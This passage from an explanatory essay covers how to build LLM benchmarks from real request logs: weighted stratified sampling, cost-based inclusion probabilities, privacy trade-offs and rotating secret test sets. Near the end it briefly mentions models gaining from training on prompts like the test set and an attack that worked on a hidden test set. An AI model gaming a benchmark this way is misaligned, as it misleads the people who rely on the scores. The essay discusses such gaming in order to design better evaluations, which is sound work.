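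A random sample can give some requests a higher chance of selection than others. Suppose a log holds a million requests, of which 0.6% are about SQL, as on Chatbot Arena. A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain about 12 SQL requests. If a model's true success rate on SQL is 70%, the estimate from those 12 would have a standard error of about 13 points. The builders could instead draw 400 SQL requests and 1,600 others, which would reduce that standard error to 2.3 points. With weights of 15 for each SQL request and about 621 for each of the others, the sample would still represent the whole log, and its effective size would fall only from 2,000 to about 1,620.

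Requests should also be sampled more often when mistakes on them cost more. *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes* (2026) derives a sampling design and unbiased estimator that minimise the worst-case variance when each outcome has known limits. In a simple version with independent draws, the best probability of including a request is proportional to the gap between its outcome's upper and lower limits. If a mistake in a contract costs ten times as much as a mistake in an email, a contract request should be ten times as likely as an email request to enter a benchmark that measures expected cost.

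The builders should publish the weights along with the strata and the date of the log. A company with a different mix of prompts can then multiply each design weight by the stratum's share of its own prompts divided by the stratum's share of the log.

The first problem is privacy, because real requests contain names, medical details and business secrets. If the builders delete every sensitive request, those requests have an inclusion probability of zero. If they make up 10% of the log, and the gap between two models on them differs by 10 points from the gap on the rest, the published gap is wrong by 1 point. The builders could instead keep sensitive prompts private and publish only their strata, weights and scores. Outsiders could then reweight the results, but could not check the grading or look for differences within strata.

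Published prompts also leak into training data, and the Arena-Hard experiment showed how much a model can gain from training on similar prompts. Builders can keep the current test set secret, regularly replace it with a new random draw, and then release the old one. Testing 50 models on 2,000 new prompts means grading 100,000 responses each time. Secrecy alone is not enough, because Allouah and Duchi's attack worked on a hidden test set.

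Drawing new samples of prompts also keeps the weights up to date as the mix of requests changes. But a model's score can then rise because users have started asking easier questions. To distinguish easier prompts from better models, builders would have to run some older models on every new sample, which adds to the cost of each update.
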